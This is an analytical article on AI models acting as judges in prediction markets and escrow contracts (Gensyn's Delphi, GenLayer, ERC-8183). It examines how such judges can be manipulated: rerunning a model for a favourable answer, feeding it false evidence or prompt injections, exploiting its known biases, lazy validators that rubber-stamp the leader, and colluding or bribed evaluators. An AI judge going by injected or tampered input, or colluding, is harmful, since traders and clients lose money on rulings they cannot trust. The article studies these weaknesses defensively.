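Delphi follows Hall's proposal closely. Anyone can create a market, choose a model from a list to settle it and write the model's prompt. Traders can read both before they bet, and Gensyn can't rewrite the market's contract after launch. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* reports that vague prompts were the easiest way to get a wrong ruling on the company's test network. Gensyn now gives creators templates with places for definitions, sources and unusual cases.

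Creators choose between two kinds of model. Hosted models, such as Claude 4.6 or GPT-5.3, can look up the evidence online, but a repeat run may not give an identical result. Open models run in Gensyn's own software and produce a receipt that anyone can use to repeat the calculation exactly. These models don't search the web, so the creator has to find the evidence and paste it into the prompt.

The receipt can't show that the evidence is true. Gensyn gives the example of a bet on whether oil will rise above $120. The creator enters a price of $107, and the model correctly answers "No". If the creator had entered a false price of $127, the model would have answered "Yes", and the receipt would have confirmed that it had reasoned correctly from that number. The market page lists the sources, so other people could notice the false price, but that wouldn't return anyone's money.

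Creators have money at stake in the markets they settle, because they supply the first funds and keep a position. According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, they also earn 1.5% of the trading volume, and they lose their initial funds if they fail to settle within 24 hours of the close. On $20,000 of trading, the fee is $300. A creator who stands to win $5,000 from a false "Yes" would have to value future fees and a good reputation quite highly to enter the correct price.

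Gensyn advises traders to look for creators with a high settlement rate. That rate measures the share of their markets that they settled, correctly or not, so a creator who entered a false price every time could still have a rate of 100%.

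## An AI first ruling with a supermajority appeal: the Gensyn proposal

According to Gensyn's settlement guide, the creator of a Delphi market runs the model, pastes in its answer and selects the outcome. The guide describes no vote afterwards, so a trader who thinks the model got a question wrong has nobody to appeal to. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, also from Gensyn, proposes a design with an appeal, which keeps UMA's two layers but changes both. An AI model gives the first ruling, and token holders can overturn it only if the share of votes to overturn reaches a threshold, alpha, which is higher than one half.

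A higher threshold makes the model's ruling harder to overturn, whether the ruling is right or wrong. This is worthwhile if the model is usually right and bettors can't influence it.

### Neutral as a potato

Gensyn calls a first ruling credibly neutral if, given the true answer and the state of the world, it doesn't depend on who has bet what. The state of the world means the news, the weather and everything else outside the contract. Suppose it rained on Tuesday. A neutral judge may get the answer wrong, but it is as likely to answer "rain" when bettors have $10 million on dry weather as when they have $100.

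UMA's proposers fail this test because they can see the bets before they propose an answer, and may have placed some themselves. Gensyn gives a potato as an example that passes, since nobody can bribe it. But a potato can't help determine whether it rained, so a useful first ruling also has to be accurate. Gensyn thinks a language model can nearly meet both requirements if its weights and prompt are fixed before the market opens.

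Withholding the bets from the model doesn't make the ruling independent of them if a bettor can rerun the model until it gives an answer they like.

### How many votes an attacker needs

Suppose the model has an error rate of e, an attacker wants a wrong outcome, and every other voter votes for the truth.

- If the ruling is right, which has a probability of 1 − e, the attacker has to overturn it and needs a share alpha of the votes.
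- If the ruling is wrong, which has a probability of e, the attacker only has to stop the others from correcting it. They need a share alpha, so anything over 1 − alpha is enough to block them.

With a 95% threshold, an attacker needs 95% of the votes to overturn a correct ruling but only slightly more than 5% to protect a wrong one.

Gensyn measures the ease of each attack as one minus the share of votes it takes, multiplies this by the probability of the case, and uses the larger result:

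*vulnerability = the larger of (1 − e) × (1 − alpha) and e × alpha*

Raising alpha lowers the first product and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting (1 − e)(1 − alpha) equal to e × alpha gives alpha = 1 − e. The vulnerability is then e(1 − e). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With a simple majority, the same model would have a vulnerability of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, ten times as high.

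This doesn't work if bettors can influence the first ruling, because e is then no longer fixed. An attacker could leave it near zero or push it towards one, whichever helps more. The vulnerability is 1 − alpha at one extreme and alpha at the other, and the designer has to plan for the larger. Any threshold other than 0.5 raises one of these values above 0.5, so a simple majority is the best choice, with a worst-case vulnerability of 0.5.

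UMA's usual record is much better than this worst case. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) finds that first proposals on Polymarket matched the final settlement in 99.76% to 99.90% of cases in each month from September to November 2025. These figures probably overstate the proposals' accuracy, since an unchallenged wrong proposal becomes the settlement. But the GPT-4o system that Vass and colleagues tested for Chainlink matched only 89.3% of outcomes. At that error rate, the best threshold is about 89% and the vulnerability is 0.096. Newer models should do better, but a market that switched to an AI first ruling could still lose some accuracy in ordinary cases in exchange for protection in the few that somebody wants to manipulate.

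### Ease of attack is not the chance of losing

A vulnerability of 0.0475 doesn't mean that attackers win 4.75% of the time, because the formula ignores how many votes any real attacker has. Under the same assumptions, a model with a 5% error rate gives the following chances of a wrong final outcome:

| Attacker's share of the votes | Simple majority | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% |
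| 25% | 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% |
| 96% | 100% | 100% |

The higher threshold is far better against an attacker with 60% of the votes but slightly worse against one with 25%. Smaller holders are more common. *SoK* (2025), a study of decentralised prediction markets, found that the five largest UMA wallets together had 45.6% of the votes, so none had a majority but the largest had at least 9%. Under a 95% threshold, that wallet alone could have stopped any wrong ruling from being overturned.

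Buying the votes would also be cheaper, since 5% of all UMA tokens would have cost about 2.3 million dollars at the May 2026 price, a tenth of the price of 50%. UMA concedes in its *DVM 2.0 FAQ* that the fear of making the token worthless is an imperfect deterrent, and that fear should deter someone even less when they block a single correction with 5% of the votes.

The best threshold also depends on the decision to use the larger of the two products. If we add them instead, the total keeps falling as alpha rises, as long as the model is right more than half the time, so the best threshold would be 100%, which would practically abolish the appeal. The 95% figure therefore depends on how Gensyn chose to weigh the two attacks, and someone with a different view of the likely attackers could reasonably choose another number.

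### When other voters aren't honest

In the table, an attacker with 25% of the votes has no chance against a simple majority, yet a holder with just over a quarter of UMA's tokens reportedly forced the false "Yes" on the Ukrainian minerals deal. Unless low turnout gave that holder more than half of the votes cast, other people must have voted for the false answer too.

They had a reason to, because UMA penalises voters in the minority. *SoK* compares such votes to a beauty contest in which judges win by picking the contestant the other judges will pick. Voters usually settle on the truth because it is the obvious answer to agree on, unless a large holder has visibly backed something else. The penalty is only 0.1% of the voter's stake, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, but it may still sway voters with no bet on the outcome.

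A supermajority requirement would help against such herding if the model had ruled correctly, since the large holder would need almost everyone to follow to overturn the ruling. If the model was wrong, the requirement would encourage herding toward the wrong ruling. Voters who expect the first ruling to survive have a reason to vote for it, which makes it the obvious answer to agree on. Gensyn's proposal doesn't specify who pays a penalty when a ruling survives with 90% of the votes against it. If the penalty followed the outcome, the 90% who voted against the ruling would have to pay the 10% who voted for it.

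Honest voters can also disagree. Gensyn acknowledges that its analysis assumes each question has a factual answer, and "was this a suit" does not have one. With a 95% threshold for overturning the model's ruling, 6% of voters who sincerely interpret "suit" as the model did could keep the ruling in place even if everyone else voted against it.

### What UMA does with a failed vote

UMA's *Increase SPAT to 65%* proposed in 2025 that 65% of staked tokens (those locked up in order to vote), up from 50%, should have to agree before a vote passes. UMA's documentation now gives 65% as the rule. Gensyn's comparison still uses 50%, and it counts only the tokens voted. The difference matters when turnout is low, because under UMA's rule someone with a quarter of the staked tokens can't win alone, however few other people vote.

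But a threshold that counts all staked tokens can't be met if it is higher than the turnout. In 2025 turnout averaged 92% and fell as low as 67%, which is why UMA settled on 65%. A 95% threshold would usually be missed even if every voter agreed. Gensyn's version avoids this by counting only the tokens voted, but when turnout is low, fewer tokens are needed to block a correction. At 67% turnout, about 3.4% of the staked tokens would be enough.

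The two designs also treat a failed vote differently. Under Gensyn's design the first ruling stands, whereas on UMA the holders vote again, and the question can go unresolved after four or five failed rounds. In a July 2025 dispute on UMA, "Yes" fell short with 65.2% of the vote, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution*. The other 34.8% went to "Too Early" and came from fewer than 6% of the voters, including some of the largest holders. They only delayed the result, but under Gensyn's design the same share of the vote could have made a wrong first ruling permanent.

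Voting again seems to help people agree. UMA had to repeat 14 votes in a year, and 13 of them passed on the second attempt. But the average majority in those 13 was 77%, well below 95%.

### Tampering passes the neutrality test

The proof takes the state of the world as given, so it does not rule out a bettor changing the ruling by changing the evidence. If a bettor heats a weather sensor, as may have happened in Paris, a model that reads the false temperature is still neutral by definition, because anyone who consulted that sensor would get the same answer whatever the bets were.

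A high threshold then helps the cheat. Suppose tampering raises the error rate in one market from 5% to 60%. With a 95% threshold, the vulnerability becomes 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, compared with 0.30 for a simple majority. Even if most voters knew about the heater and the rules let them ignore the reading, a cheat with 6% of the votes could stop them correcting the result. False news articles and prompt injections cause the same problem. Gensyn lists robust data sources as a separate requirement and leaves them for a later article.

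### Mistakes that traders can predict

A low average error rate offers little protection if traders know which questions the models will get wrong. One question in Kota's test was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. According to the sources, the House version would cut about $625 billion and the Senate's would add more than $200 billion to that. The right answer was "Yes", but all three models answered "No" because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

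A trader who notices this tendency can look for markets where something has almost certainly happened but an explicit statement is hard to find, and buy "No" shares, which should be cheap. If the model wrongly rules "No", the trader needs only a little over 5% of the votes to protect the ruling. Anyone who can run the model on old questions can search for such tendencies before betting.

Gensyn distinguishes this kind of planning from the luck of an honest bettor who later finds that the model has made a mistake in their favour. The lucky bettor can exploit whichever mistake occurs, but someone who has bet on a particular wrong answer needs the model to give that one. If e* is the model's highest chance of giving any single wrong answer, the formulas for an attacker who plans ahead become:

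*best threshold = (1 − e) ÷ (1 − e + e\*)*

*vulnerability = e\* × (1 − e) ÷ (1 − e + e\*)*

Suppose a model names the wrong winner of a five-candidate election 5% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the four losers, e* is 1.25%, the best threshold is 98.7% and the vulnerability is only 0.012. If it always errs towards the most famous loser, e* is 5% and the vulnerability is back at 0.0475. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistake falls on that answer.

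Errors also cluster by subject. Kota's best method did well on sports but was wrong on 42% of the questions about companies. If a model was right 95% of the time overall but wrong on 42% of company questions, those questions would have a vulnerability of 0.40 under a 95% threshold.

Gensyn recommends testing a model on old questions with known answers and paying people to find its biases. This would at least show which subjects the model should not rule on. Gensyn also suggests that hard, obscure questions attract less money, so people are less tempted to manipulate them. That is probably true of most such questions, but the one about Zelensky's suit was hard and still attracted huge bets.

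### A different threshold for each ruling

A model could also report how likely each ruling is to be wrong, and the contract could use that estimate to set the share of votes needed to overturn it. A ruling with a 2% chance of error would take 98% of the votes to overturn, and one with a 40% chance would take 60%. This works only if the model's estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the rulings it gives a 5% chance of error are wrong.

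Kota's results give an idea of how much this could help. The panel's majority vote was right 83% of the time, so a single threshold would be 83%. Splitting the questions by the models' agreement and confidence gives each group its own threshold:

| Panel's answers | Share of questions | Error rate | Own threshold | Vulnerability with own threshold | Vulnerability with 83% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
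| Unanimous, more confident | 47% | 2% | 98% | 0.021 | 0.167 |
| Unanimous, less confident | 35% | 25% | 75% | 0.185 | 0.204 |
| Split two to one | 18% | 42% | 58% | 0.244 | 0.350 |

Separate thresholds reduce the average vulnerability from 0.21 to 0.12. Most of the gain comes from the easy questions, where a high threshold protects rulings that are nearly always right. The improvement may be a little smaller on new questions, since Kota set the confidence cutoff using the same questions that the improvement was measured on.

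The thresholds in the table use measured error rates rather than the models' own estimates, which look too optimistic, since the median confidence was 91%. When the models disagreed, their confidence had almost no relation to whether the panel was right. The panel was right 57% of the time when average confidence was high and 58% when it was low.

Bettors could manipulate the model's confidence as well as its ruling. Someone who expects to lose could publish contradictory reports to lower the model's confidence in a correct ruling, so that fewer votes would be needed to overturn it. Gensyn therefore requires the confidence to be as independent of the bets as the ruling is.

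### Asking the model again

Gensyn suggests a series of appeals in which either party can pay for a more expensive model, with a token vote only as the last resort. Gensyn's earlier essay, *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised*, proposes that the market's creator set every such step in advance, including how the process ends.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the appeal back to the same model. The design is for markets on questions with no official answer, such as which AI model is best at a task. Traders submit the evidence that determines the result, and a model accepts or rejects each piece and gives its reasons. A challenger can then put up money and write a counter-argument, which the model reads before ruling again. The challenger gets the money back with a small reward if the model changes its decision, and loses it otherwise.

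Nobody can win this appeal by buying votes, and a good counter-argument could correct an oversight. But a model that requires explicit confirmation may well require it again, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure. The right to object also goes to the highest bidder in an auction. A trader who benefits from a wrong decision could outbid the honest challengers and then submit a deliberately weak argument. The paper calls for a limit on bids to keep wealthy traders from dominating disputes, but a limit wouldn't prevent this tactic if the trader could afford the maximum bid.

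## GenLayer: panels of AI validators with appeals

GenLayer is a blockchain project whose smart contracts can read web pages and ask a language model questions. A panel of AI judges must accept the model's answer before it takes effect. GenLayer sends each appeal to a larger group of models rather than back to the model that made the first ruling, which might repeat its mistake.

### One leader and four checkers

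GenLayer calls its judges validators. Each one is a computer whose operator has locked up some of the project's tokens, called GEN, and picked a language model for it. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* describes the procedure, which for the 10,000-dollar market study would go like this:

1. The network draws five validators at random and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader's model reads the brief and the study and proposes a result, such as "pay the seller".
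3. The other four run their own models on the same question and compare the answers with the leader's.
4. If a majority of the five agree with the proposal, the network accepts it. If not, a new leader makes a proposal.
5. The result becomes final if nobody appeals in time.

Validators encrypt their votes at first, GenLayer explains, which should keep them from copying each other.

An operator needs at least 42,000 GEN to run a validator, and only the 1,000 validators with the largest stakes can serve. A larger stake improves a validator's chance of selection, but the formula takes the square root of the stake, so doubling it raises the validator's weight by only about 41%. GenLayer says this prevents large holders from dominating, but a holder can get around it by splitting tokens among several validators. Someone with four times the minimum stake gets twice the weight of a minimum stake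 by running one validator and four times the weight by running four, though they must also pay to run three more computers.

### When two answers count as the same

Two models will almost never explain a verdict in the same words, so the validators need a rule for when answers match. GenLayer calls this rule the equivalence principle, and the contract's developer writes it. The rule can require identical output, have a model compare the answers against written criteria, or use custom code. In GenLayer's example of a hurricane insurance claim, two answers match if both confirm a hurricane and roughly agree on its category and location. In GenLayer's sample contract about a wizard guarding a gold coin, the validators compare only their decisions on whether an adventurer should get the coin.

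A loose rule gives the leader some control over the result. Suppose validators estimating storm damage accept any figure within 10% of their own. If they all estimate $10,000, a leader who favours the policyholder can propose $11,000 and get it accepted.

Comparing only the validators' yes or no answers avoids this problem but hides their reasons. Suppose two of five validators think the market study has too few proper interviews, two others think its recommendations ignore the data, and the fifth finds nothing wrong. Four of the five reject the study, so the buyer gets a refund. If the contract had asked about each requirement in a separate transaction, the interviews and the recommendations would each have passed by three votes to two, and the seller would have been entitled to the money.

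Developers can also turn the comparison off to save on fees and trust the leader's answer. A single model then decides the case, so anyone about to lock money in a contract should first check whether its developer has done this.

### From five validators to eleven

If the panel approves a bad study, the buyer can appeal by posting a bond, and seven new validators then vote on the existing result. If most of them reject it, a new leader proposes a result to a panel of 11, drawn from the 12 validators who have taken part so far. A further appeal brings in 13 new validators, and if they overturn the result, the next panel has 23 members. After that, the panels grow to 47, 95, 191, 383, 767 and then 1,000.

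These sizes come from a simulator that GenLayer's developers wrote to test the system's fees. The official documentation, GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, says only that the number of validators doubles each round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part.

The first ruling has an advantage in the larger panel because the original validators vote again. If all five approved the study and their models give the same answer as before, the buyer needs the votes of six of the seven newcomers. But the original validators have a financial reason to reconsider, since they pay a penalty when an appeal overturns their ruling.

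The buyer has to appeal within the finality window. GenLayer's *Finality* doesn't give the window's length, but says it is longer for contracts that consult a model or the web than for ordinary code. Anyone can skip the wait by paying for all the validators to vote at once. Even then, a result may not be safe if it depends on an earlier ruling that somebody can still appeal, because the network would have to recompute the result if that ruling changed.

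An appeal may also rest on different evidence, because a web page may have changed since the first panel read it. This helps if a newspaper has published a correction, but it also gives a party time to edit a page before the next panel reads it.

### Who can afford to appeal

According to GenLayer, a successful appellant gets back one and a half times the bond, and an unsuccessful one loses all of it. An appellant with no other interest in the case therefore needs a two-thirds chance of winning to break even. The documentation doesn't state how large the bond is, though the simulator ties it to the size of the panel.

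If the bond were 100 dollars, a buyer with 10,000 dollars at stake would gain on average from appealing with a 1% chance of success. A buyer with 50 dollars at stake would need a 50% chance, and would have to post a bond worth twice the claim.

Someone also has to pay the validators. The person who submits the original transaction can add a tip to cover possible appeals, and anyone else can contribute later, but an appeal without enough money may not proceed. GenLayer says that a transaction typically costs less than a dollar, or at most about 20 cents per validator. At that rate, the 18 extra votes in a successful first appeal would cost less than $4, and a vote by all 1,000 validators could cost up to $200. Paying $200 would be reasonable in a dispute over the market study but not over a $100 jacket. More capable models would also cost more to run.

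Strangers could help with small claims, because anyone can appeal according to the official documentation, although in the simulator only the leader or another validator can. Someone who notices an obvious mistake could post the bond and collect the 50% profit. *Genlayer Bradbury Testnet*, Maheswaran's article for a company that runs validators, describes looking for wrong outcomes to challenge as a way to earn more. But the profit depends on how the next panel votes, so a stranger who expects that panel to repeat the mistake has no financial reason to appeal.

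### Test tokens so far

GenLayer's roadmap lists three test networks and a final round of security audits before mainnet, the version meant for real use. The developers were still working on fees and penalties when they published the roadmap. The second test network, Bradbury, has since opened, and validators there are testing different models and settings. Some projects already use GenLayer's Studio in production, but it is a centralised simulation of the network, so it doesn't offer the protection of independent validators.

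A related project called Internet Court would let AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, bring disputes to a GenLayer panel. If both sides agree on the outcome, the contract settles at once. Otherwise they submit evidence, and the panel rules for one of them or returns "undetermined". In March 2026, Internet Court (2026) ran on Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no real value. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that 27 companies, led by the GenLayer Foundation, launched it as an open standard on 10 July. This backing suggests commercial interest but does not show that the panels rule correctly.

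The argument for GenLayer's design currently relies mostly on a theorem. Its documentation doesn't report any measured accuracy for the panels or how often their members agree. Someone could measure both by giving the panels a few hundred old disputes with known answers and recording which model each validator used.

### Five judges who each err 10% of the time

The French mathematician Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right more often than any single judge. As the panel grows, its chance of being right approaches 100%.

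Suppose each of five judges has an error rate of 10%. The majority is wrong if exactly three, exactly four or all five of them are wrong:

*10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.86%*

Five judges are therefore wrong less than a tenth as often as one. But if the five are copies of the same model and always give the same answer, the panel is still wrong 10% of the time.

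A real panel will be somewhere in between. Suppose each model still errs in 10% of cases, but all the models make the same mistake in 6% of cases, and their remaining mistakes are independent. The table compares this with fully independent mistakes, and with a hard question that each model independently gets wrong 60% of the time.

| Number of judges | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake in 6% of cases | Hard question |
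|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 6.1% | 68% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 75% |
| 23 | almost 0% | 6.0% | 84% |

When every model makes the same mistake, going from five judges to 23 does almost nothing to correct it. On the hard question, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer, because the theorem works in reverse when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. Such questions are probably unusually common among appeals, since few people will risk a bond to dispute something as easy to check as a football score.

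### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

GenLayer relies on validators choosing different models, so it matters how much those models have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

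They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although neither company has publicly described a connection between the two models.

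Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a pair's agreement rate was 2 percentage points higher if the models shared a developer and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Shared origins mattered more on Hugging Face, where a common developer and base architecture together added 14 points and the same gain in accuracy added 5. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An operator who upgrades to a better model may therefore make a panel more accurate but less diverse.

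Some of this agreement may come from the test questions rather than from similarities between the models. If the answer key to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong. This would happen most often with accurate models, so it could account for part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others.

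The 60% figure also can't be used directly in the jury calculation, because two judges who are both wrong always agree when a dispute has only two possible verdicts. For such disputes, the calculation depends on how often one model is wrong when another is. In Kota's test on Kalshi questions, Llama usually erred when DeepSeek did.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to judging whether a study meets a brief. The models tended to deviate from the researchers' own ratings in the same direction, with a typical correlation of around 0.65. This correlation probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. If the human rater was too generous to one applicant, all 20 models would look too harsh on that applicant, even if each had judged the résumé well.

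In a simulated job market based on these ratings, up to 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants at random. Many of those applicants may have deserved rejection, so the 20% figure isn't an error rate. But it suggests that someone rejected by one model can't expect many fresh chances from others.

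Shared mistakes could matter even more when a seller uses AI to do the work. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grader. If an AI writes a market study containing a plausible but false claim, a panel of similar models may well accept the claim.

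### Paid to agree

GenLayer's *Economic Model* says validators earn rewards for "correctly validating transactions". But the network can detect only which answer most validators gave, not whether it is correct. In the simulator, validators in the majority earn a fee, the leader earns extra, and those in the minority pay a penalty "for being incorrect". Kleros, which uses human jurors, also splits its fees among those who vote with the majority.

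If validators earned the same fee whatever they answered, they could answer at random and save the cost of running a model.

But on a hard question, the penalty gives validators the same reason UMA's voters have to follow the expected majority. If a validator's model finds the market study inadequate, but the validator's operator knows that most models are lenient about interviews, voting to approve payment is safer. The operator could even instruct the model to predict the other validators' answers instead of judging the study.

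An operator can also run a lazy validator, which skips the model and always agrees with the leader. If the other four validators are honest and have independent error rates of 10%, an honest fifth validator would be in the majority about 90% of the time. A lazy one would be in the majority about 93% of the time, because its own vote helps the leader's proposal pass, and it would pay nothing to run a model. Two lazy validators and the leader form a majority of three, so every proposal passes. GenLayer can take part of a validator's stake for missing a deadline, but a lazy validator answers on time. The roadmap lists how to treat lazy validators among the questions that Bradbury should answer.

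The same payments discourage operators from using unusual models. Suppose 70% of validators use one popular model, 30% use another, and the two disagree about a case. Validators with the popular model will be in the majority 92% of the time, and those with the other model 35% of the time, whichever model is right. Operators who notice this will switch to the popular model. Maheswaran writes that Bradbury promotes a diversity of models to make their answers less correlated, but the fees encourage operators to use the same one.

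### Bribed validators and popular mistakes

Larger panels protect well against a small group of corrupt validators. If an attacker's validators have a 20% chance of filling each seat, the attacker will hold a majority on a panel of five about 6% of the time. This falls to 1.2% on a panel of 11 and 0.06% on a panel of 23. An appeal also helps when the random draw has seated several careless validators.

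But larger panels also make a popular model more likely to win when it is wrong. If 70% of validators use that model, they will hold a majority on 84% of panels of five, 92% of panels of 11 and 98% of panels of 23. The appeal may not even reach a larger panel, since users of the less popular model would hold a majority among the seven new validators who decide whether to overturn the first ruling only 13% of the time. A buyer who was right to appeal would then usually lose the bond as well as the case.

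Limiting each panel of five to two validators per model would stop any model from deciding a case alone. But the network would need to verify which model each validator runs, and two models with different names can still make the same mistake.

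## ERC-8183: escrow for work done by AI agents

ERC-8183, a draft standard for smart contracts on Ethereum, has a single evaluator decide each case, whereas GenLayer normally uses at least five validators and adds more on appeal. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) proposed the standard in *ERC-8183* on 25 February, mainly for AI agents that hire each other, though people can use it too. According to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, it grew out of an internal system at Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents.

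### One job, three accounts

Suppose a company's AI agent wants to buy a translation for 100 dollars. The job has four steps:

1. The client creates the job on the blockchain, with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator. It names the provider now or before paying.
2. The two sides agree on the price, and the client locks 100 dollars in the contract.
3. The provider finishes the translation and submits its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file.
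4. The evaluator either completes the job, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.

The evaluator is an account that a person, a language model or another smart contract can control. The escrow contract doesn't check how the evaluator reached its decision. The evaluator may attach a hash of its reasons but doesn't have to. Once the money is locked, the client can't withdraw it before the deadline, which protects a provider who has started work.

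The fingerprint identifies the file the provider submitted, but doesn't show whether the translation is good or whether the evaluator could open the file. In a May 2026 test described in the *ERC-8183* (2026) thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, an evaluator rejected a job because it couldn't retrieve the file.

If the deadline passes without a ruling, anyone can trigger a full refund to the client, even if the provider delivered on time. So if the evaluator goes offline, the client can get the money back and may already have the translation. *SoK*, an October 2026 study of the infrastructure for AI agents, found that the evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline until somebody claims the refund. Who gets the money then depends on which transaction reaches the blockchain first.

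The core standard does not allow appeals; Crapis and colleagues write that "reject/expire is final". In an April test with no real money at stake, a bug kept an evaluator's program from reading the provider's address, and the program rejected the job by default. According to the *ERC-8183* (2026) thread, the program's operator fixed the bug and tried to rule again, but the contract had already closed the case.

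The reference code, a sample implementation that comes with the standard, also gives the evaluator a reason to approve bad work. It includes an optional evaluator fee, paid only if the evaluator approves the work. At 5%, the evaluator would earn 5 dollars for approving the translation and nothing for rejecting it. Demsys, a developer of a test version, raised this problem in the *ERC-8183* thread and proposed paying the same fee for either ruling. An administrator can also change the fees after the client has paid, raising them to as much as the full 100 dollars, or replace the code entirely. Users therefore have to trust the administrator as well as the evaluator.

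### When the provider is also the evaluator

The client picks the evaluator, so a dishonest provider first has to get the client to pick an evaluator they control. They could do this by running what looks like an independent checking service under another name. According to a contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread, the provider could then submit worthless work, the evaluator would approve it, and the contract would pay. The blockchain would record an ordinary completed job even though the client got nothing.

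The client can cheat in a similar way. The standard lets clients act as their own evaluators, so a client can reject a good translation, take the refund and keep the text. A provider can refuse a job in which the client and evaluator addresses match, but this won't help if the client uses a second address as the evaluator.

*SoK*, an April 2026 survey of the security of AI agents that buy and sell, adds bribery and the creation of many fake evaluators to the list of risks. If an evaluator earns 5 dollars for honestly judging a 100-dollar job, the provider could offer 30 dollars for a false approval and still keep most of the payment.

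### Deposits, records and insurance

The simplest defence is to compare the addresses. Demsys's test contract doesn't lock the money if the evaluator has the same address as the client or provider, according to the *ERC-8183* thread. But anyone can create a second address in seconds, and a contract can't detect that one person owns both.

Demsys also lets the contract draw the evaluator at random from a pool, so a client can't simply choose itself. Evaluators join by locking up a deposit, and larger deposits improve their chance of selection. But a provider who secretly controls 10% of the deposits will get their own evaluator about one time in ten. If they submit junk for every 100-dollar job, they earn 10 dollars per job on average at almost no cost. Taking a bond of more than about 11 dollars from the provider whenever the evaluator rejects the work would make this unprofitable.

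When Demsys tried the random draw in April, the pool had two evaluators. One was the provider on both test jobs, so the other was assigned to evaluate both, according to the *ERC-8183* (2026) thread. The trial showed that the software could assign an evaluator, but it did not test how well a random draw prevents collusion.

An evaluator can also lose its deposit for a bad ruling. This deters collusion only if the deposit exceeds what the evaluator could gain from all the jobs it is judging at the time. A deposit of 1,000 dollars is too small for an evaluator judging fifty 100-dollar jobs at once. Someone must also decide whether the ruling was bad, though for some tasks a program can do this. The October *SoK* study used tasks that asked for the fingerprint of a document, which a smart contract can recompute. No such calculation can show whether a translation reads well, so a second judge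 must decide whether the evaluator loses its deposit. The lost deposit repays the client only if the rules send the money there.

Crapis and colleagues recommend deposits or reputation records for high-value jobs. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that a companion standard, ERC-8004, has separate registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. However, the suggested way of linking the two standards counts a completed job in the provider's favour, so a provider who colludes successfully also improves their record. A provider could also build a good record by playing all three roles in twenty sham jobs, paying themselves each time and losing little more than the platform's fees. Bad reviews can come from dishonest rivals as well as from victims.

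An agent's identity under ERC-8004 is a transferable token, so someone planning to cheat could presumably buy a good record instead of building one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that an agent's ability to attract jobs determines how much money clients entrust to it. A good record therefore increases both what its owner stands to lose by cheating and how much the owner could steal before anyone notices.

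The insurance proposal, *ERC-8210*, would let a provider lock up their own money to guarantee a particular job. This is closer to a bond than to insurance because no pool of customers shares the losses. If the provider locks up 100 dollars and the client's claim succeeds, the client can recover the price of the translation even though the original payment is final. The proposal covers disputes about evaluators, and its developers have discussed covering secret collusion too. But a separate resolver must judge each claim, and a dishonest provider will lock up money only if clients insist on it. The proposal also doesn't help a provider whose client secretly controls the evaluator. In July, the specification was still waiting for approval from Ethereum's editors (*ERC-8210*, 2026).

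### Two votes out of three

ThoughtProof, which builds AI evaluators, reported in the *ERC-8183* thread on an early trial in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek checked a piece of work. Two models approved the work and the third rejected it for insufficient evidence. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the threshold of 0.700, so the evaluator refused payment.

With three equal votes, the only possible scores are 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1. A threshold of 0.700 therefore requires all three models to approve. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 10% of good work and wrongly approves 10% of bad work, and their mistakes are independent:

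| Votes needed for payment | Good work refused | Bad work paid |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The higher threshold protects the client very well from paying for bad work, but it makes the provider more likely to go unpaid for good work. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A client might reasonably want unanimity for a review of code that secures a million dollars, but probably not for a translation.

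ThoughtProof has five thresholds, from 0.50 for a chatbot's answer to 0.90 for matters of life and death. It describes them as practical starting points that it has not calibrated on data. With three models, the lowest two thresholds require a simple majority and the other three require unanimity. The company uses more models for expensive jobs, so the same threshold can require a different level of agreement. With five models, for example, 0.70 requires four votes rather than unanimity.

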